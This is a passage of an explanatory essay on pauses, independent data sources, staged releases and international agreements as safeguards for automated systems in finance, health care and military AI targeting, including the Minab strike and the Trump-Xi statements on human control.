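Where people can't review every decision, a pause can give them time to intervene after something has gone wrong. During the crash of May 2010, a five-second halt in futures trading was enough for prices to steady. US regulators later introduced similar rules for individual shares. Each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index normally stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes. These pauses prevent programs from responding immediately to each other's sales and give buyers time to arrive.

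A badly designed trading halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators dropped the rule.

In war, a pause could greatly limit a fast exchange. In the earlier calculation, replies every two minutes grew to 237 units within an hour. If both countries had to wait an hour before replying, there would have been only one reply in that time, of 1.2 units, even if neither side had become more forgiving.

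No authority can make two opposing armies pause at once. A country that pauses alone is still under attack, perhaps from a missile seconds away. A pause therefore suits retaliation much better than interception. An air-defence battery can shoot down the missile immediately and leave commanders to decide whether to strike the launcher. Even this division fails if leaders fear that, while they wait, the next missiles will destroy the weapons they need to respond. An enemy who knew what triggered the pause could also use decoys to set it off before a real attack.

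The school building in Minab was not an urgent target. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A stop rule would not have saved the children in Minab, but staff could have used the pause to look for other targets with equally old records.

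Pausing an allocator can also do harm. Donated livers don't keep for long, so a transplant service that switches off its software must already have another way to choose patients. The valley's patients would gain little from a pause that stopped everyone's treatment.

### Separate sources and small first releases

A second source of data can keep a wrong reading from leading to a decision. For the border battery, adding a camera made alarms far more trustworthy, but most of the gain disappeared when the two sensors shared even a tenth of their false alarms. Designers should therefore ask what single event could mislead both sources, and check past false alarms for examples.

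Independent sources can stop an error from spreading only if someone compares them. The analyst's note about the school in Minab, for example, never reached the targeting database. Similarly, a health authority can hold both spending and medical records for years without checking one against the other.

Staged release limits how far a shared fault can spread. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 machines might have crashed instead of 8.5 million, because the company caught the real fault in less time than that. Its analysis later called for staged release of such updates. Amsterdam similarly tested Smart Check, an allocation system, in a trial and abandoned the model before wider use.

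Crashes are easy to notice, but a small trial is much less likely to reveal a rare or slow harm. An authority has to observe about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000. The valley's nurses left a year after the funding decision, so a six-month trial would have missed their departure. A new version of the border battery's software could run at one site for years before a cargo plane with a dead transponder crossed there.

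Releasing a security update in stages leaves later recipients unprotected while they wait, and attackers may study the first release to find the weakness it repairs. The usual compromise is to move through the stages quickly when the danger is urgent, which leaves less time to find faults.

### What governments have agreed to

In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating connects this to faith in officers like Petrov. The statement was a political promise without inspections. It covered only the decision to launch, so the Soviet arrangements of 1983 would already have satisfied it.

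Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, if the American account is right. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An air defence battery that fires one missile without human involvement would break the first version but probably not the second.

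*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Requiring a person's involvement would not have prevented the recent cases, because people ordered the operation against the Chinese ship and, as far as anyone knows, also approved the strike on Minab. An earlier agreement may do more to stop a mistake from growing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on plans in September for direct contact between the two governments about AI safety. Such a channel could stop a cascade at the point where neither side can explain itself, provided somebody answers and the other side believes them.

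International rules are further off. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how the two leaders differed in Shenzhen. Two days later, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to have experts draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

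So the experts have to produce a text, but the members haven't decided whether it will be binding, and no government has to change any of its weapons. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Days later, the ICRC's president argued for human control at the UN Security Council.

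Almost 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues note that it urges governments to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training addresses the weakest part of human review, but the declaration is voluntary.

In the United States, the strongest instructions are to move fast. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force in every part of the military and treats imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The strategy directs the department's staff and contains no commitments to other countries. A 2023 directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon can change either document without another government's consent.

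The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This addresses the right step in the process, but whether it would have saved the school depends on which data the new check uses. Comparing the record with recent satellite images might have revealed the playground, but rereading the same database would have turned up the same military site. Because these changes are internal, outsiders can't test them and a later commander can reverse them.

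### Whether delay is the greater risk

Supporters of faster adoption believe that all this checking could lead to more deaths than it prevents. CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate, partly because China sees AI as a way to disrupt American military superiority. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles in 2003 also supports their view, since waiting for permission each time might have led to deaths. In health care, deaths on the waiting list fell after the British liver scheme began, so some patients might have died if it had been postponed until every flaw was known.

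Those who favour supervision point to the harm a wrong quick answer can do. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, would let machines inform a decision to kill but not make it. Ramos accepts that an AI flagging contradictions between the reports might have prevented the shooting of two Rangers in Afghanistan. That system would have made the platoon slower to fire, so the dispute is about more than whether to use AI.

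The table compares the two positions for the border battery, using the same sensors and losses as before. A missed attack loses 200 units and a wrongful engagement loses 10.

| Rule | Quiet period: 10 million contacts, 100 hostile | Raid: 1,000 contacts, 100 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Fire when the radar flags a contact | 100,200 | 209 |
| Wait for both sensors | 500 | 400 |

In the quiet period, waiting for the second sensor is far better. Even if the delay let another 49 attackers through, the loss would rise only to 10,300. During the raid, firing on the radar's evidence alone is better even if the second sensor causes no delay, because its occasional misses would do more harm than the few false alarms it prevents. A battery could switch between the two rules, but a person or system would have to recognise that a raid has begun, and a few false tracks can look like the start of one.

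The figures also depend on quick decisions achieving what their supporters expect. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after AI targeting began, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the increase.

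CNAS doubts that armed forces can keep giving up caution to gain speed. Organisations now restrict what AI systems can see and do, and as the systems improve, commanders will want to relax those limits. They can do so safely only if they have good reason to trust the systems, so work on alignment may determine how fast they can operate.

Some checking would be much less burdensome than its opponents suggest. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army unit that used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Reviewing each of the first day's targets in Iran for half an hour would have taken 63 people, about 3 per cent of the staff of that older cell.
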